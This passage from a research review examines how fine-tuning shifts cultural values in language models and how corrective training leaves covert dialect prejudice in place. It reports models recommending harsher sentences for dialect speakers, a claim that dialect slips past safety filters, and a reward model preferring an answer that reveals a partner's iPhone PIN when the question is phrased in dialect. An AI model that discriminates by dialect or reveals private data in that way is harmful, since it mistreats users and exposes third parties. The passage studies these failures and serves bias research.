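where F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, G(k) is the same share for the model, and k runs from 1 to 9. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 5, W would be 5/9, or 0.56.

None of the three models did best on its own country. The Chinese Qwen3-4B did worst of all on Chinese groups, with an average distance of 0.44, because it mostly answered 7 or 8 where 52 per cent of Chinese respondents answered 1. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst on Americans. For one group of American men, it answered 5 about 90 per cent of the time, while 37 per cent of the men answered 10.

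Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned each of these two models on the five groups it represented worst, using each group's most common answers to other questions, none of them about religion. Bielik's five groups were all American, and its distance from them fell by an average of 16.8 per cent. Its distance from Slovak groups, whose average answer is close to the American one, also fell, by 10.4 per cent. But its distance from Chinese groups rose by 50.2 per cent, and the five groups it represented worst were then all Chinese. Qwen's five groups were all Chinese, and its distance from four of them rose, with an average increase of 13.9 per cent.

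They conclude that fine-tuning moved the bias from one culture to another. They also believe that Bielik learned something about American culture that carried over to religion. Qwen's results make this doubtful. Chinese respondents rate God's importance low, and Qwen already rated it too high, so its ratings must have risen when they moved further from the Chinese ones. Both models' ratings therefore seem to have risen, Bielik's after training on American answers and Qwen's after training on Chinese answers. Training on survey answers from any country could have this side effect, but a single test question isn't enough to check.

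### Higher accuracy with less disagreement

Training on each group's most common answer leaves out everyone in the group who answered differently. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured how much disagreement remains when the training data contains individual people's answers.

Ziaei used 21 World Values Survey questions and respondents from 12 countries. The model had to predict each respondent's answer from a description of about 60 words that covered age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook. Ziaei used 15 questions for training and six for testing. The most accurate model was Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-70B, which Ziaei fine-tuned with DPO on 100,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer given by someone else.

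The model, which was given descriptions of individuals, improved its accuracy on 10,000 test answers from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would score 52.6 per cent. Guessing the most common answer in each country would score 63.2 per cent, higher than the model, although that figure comes from the test answers themselves.

To measure the spread of opinion, Ziaei used the **deviation ratio**,

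σ_r = σ_pred / σ_truth,

which divides the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. It is 1 if the model's answers vary as much as people's and 0 if the model gives everyone the same answer. Ziaei calculated it for each question in each country and then took the average.

One test question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Kenyan answers averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Suppose a model predicted 1 for half the Kenyans and 4 for the other half. Its predictions would average 2.5 and each would be 1.5 from that average, so σ_pred would be 1.5 and σ_r would be 1.5/2.95, or 0.51. The fine-tuned model in fact predicted 1 for every respondent in every country, which gives a σ_r of 0.

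Over all six questions, the fine-tuned model's σ_r was 0.50, half the human spread. It was between 0.70 and 0.87 in Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Much of the loss had happened before any training on the survey:

| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy | σ_r, five Western countries | σ_r, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
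| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After fine-tuning on the WVS | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The pretrained model's answers varied more than people's. Some of that variation must be noise, but not all of it, because the answers were also slightly closer to the human distributions than the final model's were. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then halved the variation while adding less than one point of accuracy, and a large gap opened between the Western countries and the rest. A developer who adapts an instruction-tuned model to a country such as Nigeria may therefore start with a model that has already lost much of this variation.

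A model that gives one best guess per person inevitably loses some spread, because people with the same description often answer differently and the model gives them the same answer. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor of the average answer for each description would have a σ_r of about 0.31. The overall figure of 0.50 is above that level, so it isn't alarming on its own. But Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below their own estimated levels, so the model missed differences it could have predicted from the descriptions.

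Ziaei tested whether sampling from the model's probabilities, instead of taking its best guess, would restore the spread. σ_r rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 at temperatures up to 1.0, the setting at which the model chooses each answer as often as its probabilities imply. This suggests that best guesses were not the only problem. The test covered only models trained with DPO, which learn to prefer one answer to another. Supervised fine-tuning on individual answers trains a model to match how often people give each one, so sampling from such a model would have been a fairer test of whether survey training has to reduce variety.

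Reinforcement learning did not solve the problem for a smaller Qwen model. Rewarding correct predictions changed almost nothing. Rewarding each answer by how common it was among real respondents lowered σ_r from 0.70 to 0.21 (both figures are from models trained with GRPO). That reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, so it encouraged the uniformity that Ziaei wanted to avoid.

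Replacing about 5 per cent of the DPO model's answers with answers from the original Qwen model raised σ_r from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out part of the test, but σ_r for Nigeria reached only 0.36. The added answers came from a much less accurate model, so the extra variety may not match the variety found among Nigerians. All these results come from six questions asked in English.

### What a shifted average shows

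Suppose a developer trains a model until its average answer to the question about wife-beating equals the Kenyan average of 3.44. The model could do this by answering 3 in 56 per cent of cases and 4 in the rest, which would give it a σ_r of only 0.17. It would match Kenya in any comparison of averages, including the Inglehart–Welzel map, but it would never answer that wife-beating is always wrong or that it is often acceptable.

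A shifted average is therefore good evidence that training has changed a model's default answers, but poor evidence that the model now represents the country, because a single answer can't represent people who disagree. For example, a model that always called military rule "very good" would be giving the most common Indian answer to that question, which only 30 per cent of Indians gave.

A narrow set of answers also doesn't show that the other opinions are gone from the model. When Ziaei had GPT-4o predict individual answers to the question about wife-beating, it gave 1 every time. When Ziaei instead had it estimate the share of people with a given description who would choose each answer, and sampled answers from those shares, σ_r rose from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o could therefore describe disagreement that was missing from its individual predictions. But this method produced far too much disagreement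 about whether family is important, and overall accuracy fell from 51.2 to 39.5 per cent. Ziaei didn't try it on the models fine-tuned on the survey, so it is unknown whether they could still describe the opinions missing from their answers.

How much a model's answers should vary also depends on its use. A researcher simulating a Kenyan survey needs both respondents who excuse wife-beating and respondents who condemn it, but a chatbot advising Kenyan users does not have to excuse it as often as the survey's respondents do. A chatbot has much less reason to favour one answer on confidence in the government, another of the six questions, yet the fine-tuned model's answers to that question had less than half the spread of the human answers.

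## Attitudes to dialect speakers before and after corrective training

Developers also use value training to remove things a model has learned, such as racist stereotypes from web text. African American English has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. Researchers can use it to test how much of the bias is gone, because a prompt can use the dialect to imply that someone is Black without saying so. A model's bias is **overt** if it appears when the prompt names the group, and **covert** if it appears when the only cue is the person's dialect.

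### Matched-guise probing

Sociolinguists have long played listeners recordings in two dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this technique for language models and called it matched-guise probing. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet is "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream cus they ...", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream because they ...".

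The researchers put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found adjectives such as *lazy* or *intelligent* as the next word. Their score for an adjective x is

q(x) = average of log [p(x | African American version) / p(x | standard version)].

If *lazy* has a probability of 0.2 per cent after the first version and 0.1 per cent after the second, the pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference.

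Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with adjectives from studies in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. When the prompt named Black people, GPT-4's five strongest associations were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*. When the only cue to race was dialect, they were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. Across the models the researchers could compare, the stereotypes prompted by dialect alone were closest to those Americans reported in 1933.

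Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. When a tweet was the only evidence in a trial, the models chose conviction for 68.7 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8 per cent when it was in standard English.

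### The effect of human feedback and model size

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, to see what corrective training changed. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average q for the adjectives reported in 1933 minus the average q for all the others. They also measured how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

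| Measure | Cue in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of stereotype | Race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Strength of stereotype | Dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability | Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability | Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

A strength of 0.153 means that dialect made the stereotypical adjectives about 17 per cent more probable relative to the others. The overt stereotypes improved a great deal, but neither change in the covert ones was statistically significant. Given the reported spread, the covert stereotypes may have improved slightly, but not as much as the overt ones. OpenAI has not published everything about how it trained the two models, so they may differ in more than human feedback.

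Larger models predicted African American English better and showed less overt but more covert stereotyping. The evidence on size is harder to interpret, because the group of largest models can only have contained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were also the only two trained on human feedback. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this problem by comparing models within the same family. The models made decisions about people based on text in dialect or standard German. In all 22 comparisons with a significant difference, the larger model was more biased against the dialect speakers.

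### Fairness fine-tuning

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on the same tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They generally rated the African American versions worse, and the gap grew when they were given both versions side by side, as they might be when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52 per cent larger in the side-by-side comparison.

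Some of the gap may come from how the models judge writing rather than from prejudice against speakers. The prompts were about the tweet, not its author, and when the models rated tweets one at a time, the largest gaps were in articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. A model could give such ratings because it treats standard spelling and grammar as part of being articulate. This is a weaker explanation for gaps in ratings of intelligence or laziness.

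Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B. They used LoRA to train the model on about 1,600 pairs, so that it would give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for some traits and widened for others. The paper's lists of improved traits contradict one another, so only this general result is reliable.

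The fine-tuned model had been trained only on single ratings, so the side-by-side test was a new task for it. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on cases similar to their test, but it still misbehaved in very different ones. Kondapally and colleagues warn that training for equal scores may produce only superficial agreement. Telling the model in the prompt to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the effect varied more with the wording and from run to run.

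### Stated identity and dialect as triggers

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond to a user's stated identity and to a user's dialect. They had Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

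Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black rather than White. Dialect caused no such increase, and Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets past safety filters that react to explicit words. Their counts suggest a more modest interpretation for African American English. Excluding a few outright refusals, Gemma failed to complete 630 sentences for users who said they were Black, 116 for instructions in African American English and 95 for standard instructions with no stated identity. Claiming to be Black therefore raised failures above the ordinary level, but African American English didn't lower them below it. Instructions in Singapore English did, to 16. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures across all profiles were outright refusals. In most of the others, Gemma avoided the task, for example by asking for the full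 prompt, so many may have had little to do with safety.

The answers to dialect prompts were slightly more negative about their subjects, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The dialect was limited to a single invented instruction. The experiment shows that one model responds differently to the two cues, but it can't show why without a version of the model from before safety training.

Naming a dialect has a different effect from naming a race. When Kondapally and colleagues labelled tweets by dialect in side-by-side comparisons, two of the three models became more biased. Bui and colleagues found in a word-association test that naming a German dialect usually produced more bias than using it. Kondapally and colleagues regard their result as contrary to the finding by Hofmann and colleagues that overt stereotypes were milder than covert ones. But Hofmann and colleagues had named Black people,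 not African American English. Both results make sense if corrective training covered the names of racial groups but not the names of dialects.

### Reward models that prefer the standard

Corrective training can also strengthen an earlier pattern. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the main model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When they used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English, the models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when a user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored an answer giving a PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

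All 17 reward models also scored the standard answers higher than their translations into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. The translation programs may explain part of this, because speakers had rated text from one of the two only moderately natural. When the models scored tweets and other texts written by people against human translations into the standard, six scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher and two showed no significant difference. But these texts had no prompts and mostly came from social media, so they were unlike the answers that reward models normally score.

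To see what a preference for the standard could do, suppose training reaches its theoretical optimum. The new probability of an answer y is then proportional to

π(y)·exp(β·r(y)),

where π(y) is its probability before this stage, r(y) is its reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts. If a model replies in dialect 20 per cent of the time, and standard replies score one point higher, the share of dialect replies falls to 8 per cent when β is 1. The reward thus reinforces a default that was already there. (Developers can also reward dialect, as Painter and colleagues did.) This concerns how the model writes, and it need not make the model think worse of people who write differently.

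The finished models' preferences are consistent with such an effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that six instruction-tuned models tend to prefer continuations in standard English even after text in African American English. After a tweet that began "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Adding a dialect direction to the hidden states shifted this preference more than LoRA fine-tuning did. But the study does not compare the models with their versions before instruction tuning, so the preference could come from pretraining alone.

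The bias of reward models may come partly from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one rated forms of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference. The study didn't test dialect, but a reward model could inherit a preference for standard English in the same way.

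Newer reward models don't show a uniform penalty. Yang kept the answer to a reasoning problem the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models showed a significant preference for one dialect, but on average the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning. The effects were small. These results don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, who varied the answer as well as the question.

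### Whether the prejudice resisted training or training missed it

The prejudice in GPT-3.5 may have remained because it is hard to train away, or because the training did not address it. Training aimed directly at judgements of dialect speakers would help distinguish these explanations. It should have little effect if the first is correct, and work about as well as it does for named groups if the second is.

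Hofmann and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that developers know about overt racism and remove it through data filtering and human feedback, but have no measures against covert racism. The data that Mire and colleagues examined fit this account, since African American English was rare in the datasets used to train reward models. The lack of such measures can explain why the covert prejudice survived, but it doesn't show that training against it would have worked.

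Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of that in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, using the words *black* and *white* instead of dialect. With an explicit prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between *black* and guns. With an implicit prompt, they asked it to pair *black* and *white* with words such as *wallet* and *revolver*. A score of 50 per cent on the implicit test would mean no bias.

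| Biased answers | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The aligned model seemed to interpret *black* and *white* in the implicit prompts as colours. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced them, biased answers fell to 38.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3 8B on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms, and its implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 42.4 per cent. Since so few examples weakened the association, it was not very resistant to training, and the original training had probably not addressed it. The model may still store the association, because the examples taught it to recognise race but did not contradict the association.

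Neither explanation predicts that alignment would raise implicit bias from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. Part of the rise may come from better instruction following, since a model that can barely follow the instructions answers partly at random, which keeps its score close to 50 per cent.

The most direct evidence on dialect itself is the fairness fine-tuning by Kondapally and colleagues, though the results are less clear-cut. Some gaps narrowed after training on about 1,600 pairs, so the bias could be at least partly reduced. But the improvement didn't carry over reliably to side-by-side ratings. The prejudice may be resistant, or matching scores may be a poor way to target it. A better test would give two copies of one pretrained model equal amounts of feedback, one about named groups and the other about dialect speakers, and then evaluate both on unfamiliar tasks. If the second copy improved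 much less, that would be evidence of resistance.
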